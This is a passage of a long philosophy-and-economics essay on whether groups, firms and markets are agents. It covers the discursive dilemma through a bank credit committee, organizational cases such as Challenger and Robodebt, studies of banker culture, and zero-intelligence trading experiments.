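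Under a conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on the loan. It refuses, as every member wants, but it gives up completeness because it has no view on the conditions. It cannot tell the printer whether the problem was her solvency, the collateral or the price. If the secretary records the majority view on each condition anyway, the minutes will show that all three conditions hold and that the bank refused the loan, which breaks the bank's own rule. The justices in *Tidewater* left a record of this kind.

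A sequential procedure takes the questions in order and lets earlier answers settle later ones. If the committee starts with solvency, the collateral and the price, it has to grant the loan. If it starts with the loan, it refuses. It then accepts that the printer is solvent and the collateral sound, so it has to conclude that the price is wrong, although Bashir and Carla both think it is right. If it still starts with the loan but considers the price before the collateral, it finds the price right and the collateral unsound. The members' views are the same in each case, so Moen's agenda setter could choose the result by choosing the order.

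Groups often follow such a procedure without planning to. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. Unless it revises one of those votes, they limit how it can consistently vote in September on whether to cut other spending.

The committee can also give up anonymity and delegate everything to one person. If it delegates to Carla, it refuses the loan because the collateral is unsound, and the views of Ann and Bashir no longer count. A milder version lets the chair decide only when the votes conflict.

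A group can keep all three conditions on the function if it gives up completeness. With k questions on the agenda, a group that accepts a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it will never contradict itself. The credit committee has four questions, so a proposition would need more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three members. The committee would refuse the loan and take no view on the conditions for granting it. List and Pettit think most groups with such a demanding rule would be unable to get anything done.

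Discussion might also remove the problem by bringing members' views closer together. List proved that majority voting produces consistent judgments in a group with an odd number of members if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, and her judgments are consistent. Ann, Bashir and Carla can't form such a line. Each is the only one to reject some condition, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

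### When everyone is against the decision

The loan to the printer conflicts with the Pareto principle, which economists use as a minimal test of a good collective decision. The principle says that a group should not choose an outcome if every member prefers another.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studies this conflict using three judges whose votes on a negligence claim follow the committee's pattern. Without assuming systematicity, he considers groups that settle each reason separately and then derive the decision, as any premise-based procedure does. The objection that no sensible group would vote independently on the reasons and the conclusion therefore doesn't apply to his results.

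The credit committee can easily avoid this by accepting a condition only if more than two thirds of the members do. If all three conditions pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member must accept all three and favour the loan. The printer's conditions each get exactly two thirds, so they fail. The bank avoids a loan that nobody wants, but it records that she is insolvent when most of the committee thinks otherwise.

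This remedy fails for other lending rules. Suppose the bank adds a fourth condition, that the borrower has experience in her trade, and lends if at least three of the four hold. With simple majorities, the old problem returns if everyone agrees that the printer lacks experience and each member doubts a different one of the other three conditions. Those three conditions pass and the bank lends, although each member counts only two. If the bank instead requires unanimity for each condition, it can refuse a loan that every member wants to make. This happens if everyone agrees that she is solvent but each member doubts a different one of the other three conditions. Each member then counts three, but only solvency passes.

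Nehring considers decisions that depend on at least four conditions and require more than one of them, but not all, to hold. He proves that every well-behaved method of settling each condition separately will sometimes produce a decision that every member opposes, unless it lets one person decide everything.

The conflict can also arise when people give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In another of Nehring's examples, two people share the profits of an investment that pays ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives them 10 and 90, so both put the chance of success at 9 per cent and would decline. If they average their estimates, each event gets 50 per cent, the chance of success becomes 25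 per cent, and they invest. If they instead multiply the two estimates for each event and take the square root, they get 30 per cent per event and 9 per cent overall, which agrees with both investors. But Nehring shows that for some more complicated investments, no method that treats people alike and handles each event separately will always respect a unanimous opinion.

Nehring thinks the investors should decline, because it is their money. He is less sure about two trustees who have the same opinions as the investors but invest on behalf of a child. The trustees' own preferences don't matter, and their judgments matter only as evidence. If the events are independent, all of that evidence is in their estimates of each event, and their agreement about the whole investment adds nothing to it. So the pair may be right to invest, although either of them would be right to decline as sole trustee.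 Nehring suggests that resolving this paradox involves a group agency that does not reduce directly to the agency of the individuals.

A credit committee lends depositors' money, so its members resemble the trustees more than the investors. His argument therefore gives the bank some reason to grant the printer's loan. It gives less support to the idea that there is another agent besides the members. The average of ten thermometer readings can be more accurate than any single reading and match none of them, but that doesn't mean there is an eleventh thermometer. The trustees may likewise have good reason to act on an estimate that neither of them believes, even if no one else believes it.

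### What the committee shows about reduction

In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit use the theorem to argue that if a group is to be rational, its judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition alone. It must be a function of their whole sets of judgments. They call this dependence set-wise rather than proposition-wise supervenience, and other philosophers call it holistic.

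In a second committee, all three members think that the printer is solvent, the collateral sound and the price wrong. They all oppose the loan, as Ann, Bashir and Carla do, but here a premise-based procedure leads to a refusal. The members' opinions of the loan therefore don't determine the verdict, which depends only on the rule and the nine judgments about the conditions.

The example therefore refutes a simple reduction, on which "the committee favours the loan" means that most of its members favour it. It does not refute a longer reduction, on which the sentence means that at least two members think the printer is solvent, at least two think the collateral is sound, at least two think the price is right, and the members have agreed to lend when at least two of them accept each point. This description mentions only people, their judgments and their agreement. Mandelbaum objects that such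 descriptions presuppose an institution, but his objection applies equally to a committee whose members all favour its decision, so the discursive dilemma does not strengthen it.

The loan also does badly on the test that List himself proposed with Spiekermann, which asks whether an outcome would survive changes in the individuals. Each condition passed by one vote. If any one of the six yes votes had been a no, with the other votes unchanged, the printer would not have got her press. The individual votes made a difference, so citing them explains the outcome well.

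List and Pettit accept that groups depend on their members. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds the main philosophical interest of their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, in the tension between its claims that group agents are irreducible and that all social explanations should be in terms of individuals. Their answer is that a rational group's attitudes cannot be any simple function of its members' attitudes. They describe a "straw-vote procedure", in which members who find that a new vote conflicts with the record consider all the ways to restore consistency and then vote on which one to adopt. After the printer's case, for example, the committee might give up its finding on the price, and next month, in a similar case, its finding on the collateral. Over many years, an account of the bank's views in terms of who voted for what would become very long. That is a reason to explain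 the bank's conduct at the level of the bank, but it does not show that the longer account would leave anything out.

### Flanagan's reply: groups without full rationality

Flanagan accepts the aggregation results and agrees with List and Pettit that the intentions people ascribe to groups cannot all be both fully rational and determined by a rule from the members' attitudes, but he draws the opposite conclusion. List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational, and infer that some of them follow no such rule and so are irreducible. Flanagan keeps the rule and infers that group agency is non-rational, in the sense that a group's intentions need not fit its beliefs. Groups must still meet some minimal standards, such as not preferring one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

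Flanagan's argument depends on how people find out what a group intends. A customer can ask a loan officer what she intends and take her word for it, because she knows her own mind without studying her neurons. A bank cannot speak for itself, so its spokeswoman has to learn its decision from other people, and in the end somebody must know how the members voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision. He concludes that if people can identify a group's intention at all, a rule must have determined it.

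Court practice gives Flanagan some support. Lawyers had no trouble saying what the Supreme Court decided in *Tidewater*, even though the majority views on the reasons implied the opposite result. Judges don't normally hold another vote on which of their conflicting views to abandon. Flanagan also observes that the straw-vote procedure, as List and Pettit describe it, is itself a rule for turning members' votes into a group attitude. If he is right, even their example of a group reflecting on its own views doesn't support irreducibility.

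The weak point in Flanagan's argument is his claim about knowledge. People can tell what a dog wants even though it can't tell them and they know nothing about its brain. Similarly, a regulator could infer from ten years of lending that a bank avoids restaurants, without knowing how its committees vote. Flanagan thinks that behaviour without testimony can reveal attitudes like anger, but not a decision to offer a particular contract. That is plausible for a single decision like the printer's loan, but less so for a standing policy such as the ceiling on restaurant defaults in the previous section, which an outsider could detect from how the deposit changed with the default rate.

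In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2012), a critical notice of *Group Agency*, Sugden observes that judgment aggregation is central to List and Pettit's analysis. The question in his title therefore matters for their whole theory. If a group can be an agent while its judgments contradict one another, the theorem does not force it to adopt views that its members reject. The committee could decide every question by majority vote and accept the contradiction.

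List and Pettit considered this option in 2002 and rejected it because they could not see how such irrational judgments could guide action. Pettit had argued a year earlier that a group can have intentions only if it "collectivises reason", which means keeping its judgments consistent even when this requires overriding its members' votes. On this view, a court that leaves contradictory majorities on the record would fall short of agency to that extent. But people are still agents when they contradict themselves. A contradiction in the committee's minutes may do no harm for years, until the printer applies again and two officers rely on different pages. An agent probably needs to notice and repair only the contradictions that affect what it does, which is a weaker condition than the one in the theorem.

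### Firms that don't vote

Most firms settle few questions by voting. A chief executive instructs a head of department, who instructs a team, and even a formal board vote often ratifies what managers have already agreed. One could therefore object that the theorem applies to courts and panels but has little to do with companies.

List and Pettit do account for hierarchy. They include delegation among the ways a group can stay consistent, and they think it prevails implicitly in companies, whose directors have authority to keep the company from contradicting itself. Shareholders can revolt if they dislike the result. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens their case for irreducibility. If the chief executive's judgments count as the firm's, the firm believes whatever she believes, and the discursive dilemma never arises.

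But few executives have that much control, because they inherit commitments from their predecessors. Like the party in September, a new head of lending has to fit her decisions to contracts, policies and findings that other people approved for other reasons. She can revise some of them, but seldom all at once. So even without a vote, the bank may act on a combination of judgments that no single person has ever held.

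Hierarchies also divide questions among specialists, which can reproduce the dilemma. Nehring discusses an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which each of two people has sole authority over one of two conditions. Each accepts his own condition and rejects the other's, so the group goes ahead with something both oppose. Nehring proves that such a conflict is always possible when two conditions have no decision-makers in common.

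The printer's bank could work like this without changing any of the opinions in the table. Suppose Ann runs credit analysis and certifies solvency, Bashir runs valuation and certifies collateral, and Carla sets prices. Each signs off on the printer's application because each accepts the one condition they are responsible for. The bank then makes the loan with all three signatures, even though all three people think it is a mistake. If the printer defaults, it will be hard to say which of them to blame.

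Specialists who trusted one another might avoid this outcome. If Ann believes that Carla understands pricing better than she does, and learns that Carla has approved the price, she has good reason to drop her objection. She would then accept all three conditions and favour the loan. But she has to know that the question is open and that Carla's answer differs from hers. In a bank where each department sees only its part of the form, each of the three heads could go on thinking that nobody else had doubts.

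## Whether rules, routines and culture outlast the people

The printer's bank made a loan that all three department heads opposed, because each of them saw only part of the form. Real organizations also divide their work, and evidence about them can show how much their behavior depends on particular people. Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would be to replace the entire staff and see what changed, so the evidence comes from disasters, changes of chief executive and experiments.

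### Weber's machine

Max Weber gave the classic description of an organization that does not depend on particular people. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he described a bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices, each with fixed duties, written files and general rules to apply. Its officials are trained, work full-time for a salary and do not own their posts. Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine and the official to a cog. He noted that an invading army need only replace the top officials, and the rest will keep the administration running.

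Weber was also a leading individualist, and the two views are compatible. The cogs are people who come to work because they want their salaries and accept their superiors' right to give orders. His example of the invasion even counts against treating a bureaucracy as an agent. The tax office keeps its procedures and collects taxes as efficiently as before, but it now collects them for the enemy because its goals changed with the people at the top.

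Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people can't attend to every option and consequence, so an organization gives each member a few premises to reason from. Some are factual, such as a credit score, and others set goals or limits, such as the rule against lending without security. The officer who refused the baker reasoned correctly from premises that other people had chosen.

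### Four ways that structure produces conduct

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon describe how people in organizations pass on their conclusions but not the evidence for them. For example, a valuer might notice some damp in a warehouse, decide that it probably doesn't matter and write "sound" on the form. The credit officer then sees only the word "sound". After several such steps, even if everyone has been honest, the person who makes the decision may be more confident than anyone who saw the evidence.

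Routines can settle a question without anyone deliberating. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March studied how a department store set its prices. One rule was to divide an item's cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $6 would sell for $9.95. A computer program built from such rules predicted about 95 per cent of nearly 200 ordinary prices to the cent, using no information about the store buyer's personality. But the test covered only one department and did not check whether the rules survived a change of staff.

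Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) tested in a laboratory whether a group's shared judgment would outlast its members. People in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but a still light appears to drift in the dark. The researchers' accomplices in the group gave greatly exaggerated estimates. The researchers then replaced one member at a time until every accomplice had gone. Traces of the exaggeration survived four or five more rounds of replacement and then faded. A tradition can therefore outlast its founders without a written rule, though perhaps not for long.

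Graham Allison applied the idea of routines to governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in secrecy, but its crews then built the launch sites in their standard layout and with little camouflage, which helped American analysts recognize them from the air. This is puzzling if one planner in Moscow wanted secrecy throughout. Allison explained it with his organizational-process model, in which the shippers and the builders each followed their own procedures. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992) objected that Allison underestimated routines, since simple rules can combine to produce sophisticated behaviour.

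The better Allison's model explains a state's actions by its routines, the less reason there is to treat the state as a single agent with a plan, even if those explanations cannot be reduced to facts about individuals.

A target can also replace the purpose it was meant to serve. Senior managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted staff to sell several products to each customer and measured success by the number of accounts opened. According to *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2002 and 2016. Staff who missed their quotas lost their jobs, and managers who met them got promoted. New employees heard about ethics in training but learned from colleagues that meeting quotas mattered more. The quotas would have predicted the bank's conduct better than its stated goal of good customer relationships. Much of this conduct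 is still reducible to individual motives, because employees wanted to keep their jobs.

Quotas like these also change who works at a bank. Employees who won't open false accounts are more likely to miss the quota and leave, so those who remain tend to be willing to open them. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organizations generally become more uniform in this way. Individualists can welcome this idea, since it explains conduct by the character of the staff. But replacing one branch manager with someone similar makes little difference. Under List and Spiekermann's test, whether an individual matters then depends on how the bank chooses the replacement.

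### The *Challenger* launch

Divided information and routine both contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would not seal properly in the cold, and forecasters expected a freezing night. The evening before the launch, the company advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at the joints on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, and one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to approve the launch without polling the engineers. A joint failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

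A presidential commission found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' advice or the recent trouble with the seals. The NASA managers who had heard the advice considered the matter settled at their level.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch further back in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgment became the baseline for assessing the next case. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her view, the managers who made the disastrous decision mostly followed NASA's rules and were not unusually reckless.

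An individualist can fairly say that the launch depended on very few people. If the vice-president for engineering had stood by his first recommendation, NASA would probably have postponed the launch. The gradual acceptance of damage is much harder to attribute to anyone, because it developed over several years and many reviews.

There is also some evidence that the pattern outlasted the people. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators concluded that the organizational causes of the *Challenger* disaster were still present 17 years later. Vaughan helped to write that part of their report, so it does not independently confirm her theory. Still, the recurrence gives some support to explanatory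 irreducibility for the habit of accepting damage, though not for the decision to launch *Challenger*.

### Robodebt and accountability sinks

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined an automated routine with a savings target. SBS's Russian-language report on the Royal Commission describes it as a 2015 budget measure to recover about A$1.5 billion in welfare overpayments. The welfare agency, Centrelink, pursued almost 500,000 people for unlawful debts before the scheme ended in 2019.

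The scheme wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Centrelink took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26. A cleaner might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she appeared to owe money. She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that this use of averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act.

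Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that keeps the people affected by a decision from influencing anyone who could change it. For example, airline gate staff have to face passengers whose flight was cancelled but have no power over the policy that stranded them. Davies stresses that this breaks a feedback loop as well as protecting managers from blame, because complaints never reach anyone who could act on them.

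One widow who received a demand for A$3,000 gave up on legal help because the waiting list was so long, and borrowed money to pay. Others appealed, and in 2017 tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department kept averaging and did not appeal against those rulings, though an appeal could have led to a public decision.

Accountability sinks make an organization a worse agent by List's three conditions, because its conduct no longer responds to the facts. They can also make it harder to explain the organization's conduct by studying its staff, who may all see an error but have no way to correct it.

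But some of Robodebt's history depends on individuals. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not (*Monthly update March 2026*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers from another department while a Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies. If either had been candid, someone might have stopped the scheme earlier.

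The official who headed the department operating Robodebt moved in 2017 to head the department responsible for welfare policy. Because there was some continuity at the top, the fact that the scheme ran under three prime ministers is weaker evidence than it seems that it outlasted the people running it. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than the corruption findings. Even so, individuals can still be blamed for their part in it. The findings don't settle how much blame the other four deserve, since a person can be careless without being corrupt.

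### Banks in two crises

Case studies can't show how often conduct persists, because researchers choose cases in which something went wrong. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) avoided this problem by comparing how 347 American banks and similar firms fared in the crisis that followed Russia's default in August 1998 and the one that began in 2007. The banks that suffered most in 1998 should have done better the second time if banks learn from disaster, but suffered again if they keep the same business model.

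Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the crisis that began in 2007. Each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with an extra loss of 0.66 percentage points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A 1998 return that was one standard deviation lower, or about 12.5 percentage points, was also associated with a probability of failure 5 percentage points higher. The average probability for all the banks was 7.5 per cent. Returns in an ordinary period of 1997 did not predict losses in the later crisis, so the effect seems specific to crises.

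Fahlenbrach and colleagues also checked whether the chief executives could explain the pattern. In 43 per cent of the banks, the same person was in charge in 1998 and 2006. If those people had carried their own taste for risk from one crisis to the next, the link should have been stronger in their banks. The researchers found no statistically significant difference. (Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises. He said in March 2008 that "We learned a ton in '98", and the firm went bankrupt six months later.)

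A non-significant difference does not prove that chief executives are irrelevant. The study also covered only chief executives. A bank with a new one may keep its other managers, or its board may choose a successor who thinks like the last one. The effect appeared only in the larger half of the banks, and it came mainly from the fifth that did worst in 1998. With a statistical method less sensitive to extreme cases, the result for the full sample was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

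Before each crisis, the banks in the bottom third in both had grown faster than other banks, borrowed more and relied more on short-term funding. In 2006, such funding made up 18 per cent of their liabilities, against 8.5 per cent at other banks. But losses in 1998 predicted performance in the later crisis just as well after the researchers took short-term funding into account. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) report that the published version of the paper attributes the pattern to risk culture, the business model or both.

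If fast growth on borrowed money is usually profitable in a bank's market, each new chief executive may choose that strategy for the same good reason. The strategy would then outlast the people without anything in the bank preserving it. Banks may also have bought assets that looked safer after 1998 and then been unlucky, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge. Their results support the claim that a large bank's exposure to crises does not depend much on who its chief executive is. They don't show that this exposure is independent of the bank's other staff, or that the bank has goals of its own.

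### Managers who take their style with them

The best-known evidence for individualism about firms comes from executives who change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years in each of two or more large American firms. The sample covered about 600 firms between 1969 and 1999. Their statistical model has this form:

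policy = year effect + firm effect + effect of current circumstances + manager effect + error

The firm effect measures what stays the same about a firm throughout the period. The manager effect measures what two firms' policies have in common when the same manager works at each. If only firms mattered, adding the manager effects would explain nothing more.

Adding managers to the model raised the share of explained variation by more than four percentage points on average, after adjusting for the number of variables. The increase was about 11 points for acquisitions and for diversification into other industries, but only 2 for the level of debt. The firms averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager in the top quarter added 0.44 a year, and one in the bottom quarter subtracted 0.49. When an executive's first firm carried unusually high debt for its circumstances, their second firm tended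 to carry about half as much extra debt.

Boards may hire an aggressive manager because they have already decided to expand. Bertrand and Schoar tested one version of this explanation by treating each manager as having arrived at the second firm three years early. The link between policies at the manager's first and second firms almost disappeared, so the policies changed after the manager arrived, not before. But a board could still choose a policy and wait to hire someone to carry it out. Because firms do not choose executives at random, Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured managers' causal effect.

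*Managers With and Without Style* (2013), by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, examined chief executives who left for reasons outside the firm's control, such as death or ill health, because these departures are closer to a random change of manager. Firms' policies did not change by an unusual amount afterwards. They changed more after departures that boards had arranged, which suggests that boards often choose a new manager to get a new policy. This is still evidence that people influence policy, but some of that influence comes from the board.

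The disagreement with the research on banks is smaller than it seems. Bertrand and Schoar left banks and insurers out of their main sample, though including them where possible hardly changed the results. Their model also includes firm effects, so it measures what managers explain beyond the firm's lasting traits. A new chief executive may buy three competitors without changing how the bank funds itself. On risk, however, later work supports the view that individual managers matter. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo again tracked executives across firms in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020) and found that they help to explain how strongly a firm's shares move with the market.

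Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* proposes that managers matter most when the firm's environment is complex. Managers have limited attention and spend it on what they already understand. In a complex environment, this turns small differences in expertise into large differences in conduct, while in a simpler one it reduces them. If the theory is right, the pricing rules in Cyert and March's department store should survive a new buyer more easily than a bank's strategy survives a new chief executive.

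### Do bankers cheat because they are bankers?

A bank's culture might persist even when its formal rules change. This is hard to study, partly because bank staff could be dishonest either because of the culture or because dishonest people choose to work in banks. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to separate these explanations with a coin-tossing experiment on 128 employees of a large international bank.

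The researchers randomly assigned the employees to answer questions about either their work or their leisure activities. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with up to $200 at stake. No one could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should report wins on about half its tosses. According to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, the leisure group reported wins 51.6 per cent of the time and the work group 58.2 per cent. The second figure implies that the work group claimed wins on roughly one losing toss in six.

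The groups were random, so the work group should have contained no more naturally dishonest people than the leisure group, and the reminder made the difference. A University of Zurich summary says that 80 employees of other banks gave statistically similar results, while 133 people in other industries showed no such effect. It also warns against concluding that bankers in general are dishonest or that the whole industry has a bad culture.

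*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of their work had no significant effect. With or without the reminder, the Asia-Pacific bankers reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, so some in both groups apparently cheated.

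The new experiment had some weaknesses, including a prize of at most $140. To check that the reminder had worked, the researchers asked people to complete words such as "_ _ o c k", which a banker thinking about work might complete as "stock". In the Middle East, 47 of the 71 people who had received the reminder wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock". They worked for a commercial bank, where stocks may come up less often, so the check may have failed even if the reminder worked. The Asia-Pacific bankers, who solved different puzzles, passed the check.

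A more serious problem is that banks could choose whether to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Banks with something to hide had good reason to refuse, as the Zurich team pointed out in reply. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect exists in some banks and not in others, but they can't show how common it is.

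Even if the original result is right, it gives little support to irreducibility. It shows that the same person can behave differently in different roles, which makes individual character a poor guide to conduct at work. But the norm may exist only in the minds of the bankers who share it, and individualists already accept that organizations shape their members. The bankers were also cheating for their own gain, so the experiment did not measure the bank's own actions.

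### Measuring culture from outside

Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, measured the culture of British banks using data available to regulators rather than by asking staff. Their measure has 20 indicators, including internal fraud cases, customer complaints and the quality of the banks' submissions to regulators. Banks whose culture was two standard deviations below average had a 50 per cent higher risk of failure. If an average bank's risk were 2 per cent, theirs would be 3 per cent.

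The study defines culture as shared values, but fraud and complaints are possible effects of bad values. They could also come from old computers or too few staff, which might make a bank riskier whatever its employees valued. The same problem affects a recent American study by John Thornton, Yener Altunbaş and Yurtsev Uymaz, which links misconduct at banks to greater risk-taking. In Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025), they recommend closer scrutiny of any bank with even one documented offence, and boards that can challenge powerful executives. The second recommendation makes most sense if particular executives are part of the cause.

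Surveys and interviews show more directly what employees think. UNSW BusinessThink's *Culture eats compliance for breakfast* describes a review of the markets business at ANZ, an Australian bank. About 30 per cent of the staff interviewed knew of allegations of bullying or of alcohol and substance abuse by certain colleagues, and some had known for years. Staff had raised concerns repeatedly, but the leaders took no decisive action. Only 43 per cent of the Australian markets staff thought that senior leaders' actions matched their words. The leaders' failure to respond persisted even though many people knew about the problem.

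None of these studies follows a culture through a change of leadership. A case at the accounting firm KPMG Australia may soon provide some evidence. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* reports that by 2020 the firm had identified several faults in its own culture, including the priority it gave to financial returns and a reluctance to challenge senior staff. A government review published in October 2026 found little evidence that the firm had dealt with them adequately. By then, KPMG had replaced its chief executive, chairman and head of audit after a scandal became public in March. The review recommended that the government verify independently that reforms are "changing behaviour in practice" before KPMG bids for new federal contracts. If the old faults reappear under the new leaders, it will be harder to blame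 them on the people who left.

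## Whether a financial market can be an agent

A firm such as KPMG can replace its leaders and wait to see whether the old faults return, but the government bond market has no leaders to replace. All its traders will leave within a generation or so, and bond prices will probably still respond to news about inflation. This may be because the same rules and circumstances affect whoever trades there, without the market believing or wanting anything. Outlasting particular people may therefore not be enough for agency, though by that standard a market would be a better candidate than most companies.

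### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asks how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. In his example, tin becomes scarce because a source has failed or someone has found a new use for it. Its price rises, so its users switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and their users economize. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compares prices to "a system of telecommunications" and says that the whole acts as one market although none of its members surveys the whole field.

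Hayek adds that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution as the market. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) remarks on how easily people treat markets as if they were agents. It describes prices as lossy summaries, meaning that nobody can work back from the price of tin to the events that moved it.

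A market price can inform people without the market itself using the information. Like the bank's report on restaurant defaults, a price changes when the facts change. But one department at the bank reads the report and compares it with one ceiling, while thousands of people with different aims read the price of tin. When the price rises, a canner uses less tin, a mine owner digs more, and a speculator stockpiles it. A price can also inform an agent outside the market, as when a central bank studies bond prices to learn how much inflation investors expect.

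### Traders who bid at random

Economists usually explain the order in markets by traders' efforts to do as well as they can. In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment that cast doubt on this explanation. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that the experiment grew out of a course on program trading. His students had written programs to trade against one another and wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code.

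*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of program under five different patterns of supply and demand. Each market had six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Buyers knew only what each unit was worth to them, and sellers knew only their own costs. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask.

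Both kinds of program chose prices at random, up to a maximum of 200. The first could choose any price in that range, even one that lost money. The second never offered to trade at a loss, so a buyer bid below her value for the unit and a seller asked between his cost and 200. Neither kind remembered or learned anything.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible. If a buyer values a unit at 100 and it costs the seller 60, they gain 40 between them, whatever the price. The students achieved about 99 per cent. Random programs constrained to avoid losses did too, and the researchers spent months looking for a bug that might explain this result. The programs without that constraint did worse.

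A simplified auction shows how this can happen. A seller has one oven she doesn't need. One buyer values it at £100, and a large crowd of others value it at £50 each. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the oven goes to the highest bidder. In a large enough crowd, someone will bid almost £50, so the first buyer wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. The expected gain is therefore £75 out of a possible £100.

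This is the worst case. If the crowd valued the oven at £90, it would win nine times in ten, but each win would waste only £10. If it valued the oven at £10, each win would waste £90, but it would win only one time in ten. The expected loss is £9 either way. The rule that the highest bid wins limits the loss, without any bidder weighing up these amounts. Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum from 75 to 81 per cent. If the oven went to the first bidder instead, the crowd would nearly always get it, as in a lottery.

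Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the no-loss constraint assumes that traders have a minimum of good sense. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline, but no real market can stop a buyer from paying more than a thing is worth to her, because the organizers don't know its value to her. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with human traders, and 1.74 in a model where traders learned from earlier bids.

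Both objections seem right. The computer scientist Dave Cliff had also criticized the claim about prices, and in *Market-Based Systems* (2008) he calls the original results "artefactual". The finding on efficiency holds up better, though *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports that it depends crucially on an unnoticed assumption about how the auction works. This makes it harder to generalize from the experiment, but it is consistent with the idea that the rules matter a great deal.

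By List and Spiekermann's test, an explanation of the efficient outcome should cite the auction's rules and the spread of values and costs, because the outcome persists despite large changes in the traders' strategies. In that sense, it can't be reduced to what the traders were trying to do, but this doesn't show that the market was trying to be efficient. An agent with that goal would look for a way around a bad rule. If an exchange started selling to the first bidder, the random programs' trading would not make up for the lost efficiency. Someone at the exchange would have to notice the problem and change the rule back.

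### What rational traders do not guarantee

In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed why a market of rational members is not always rational itself.

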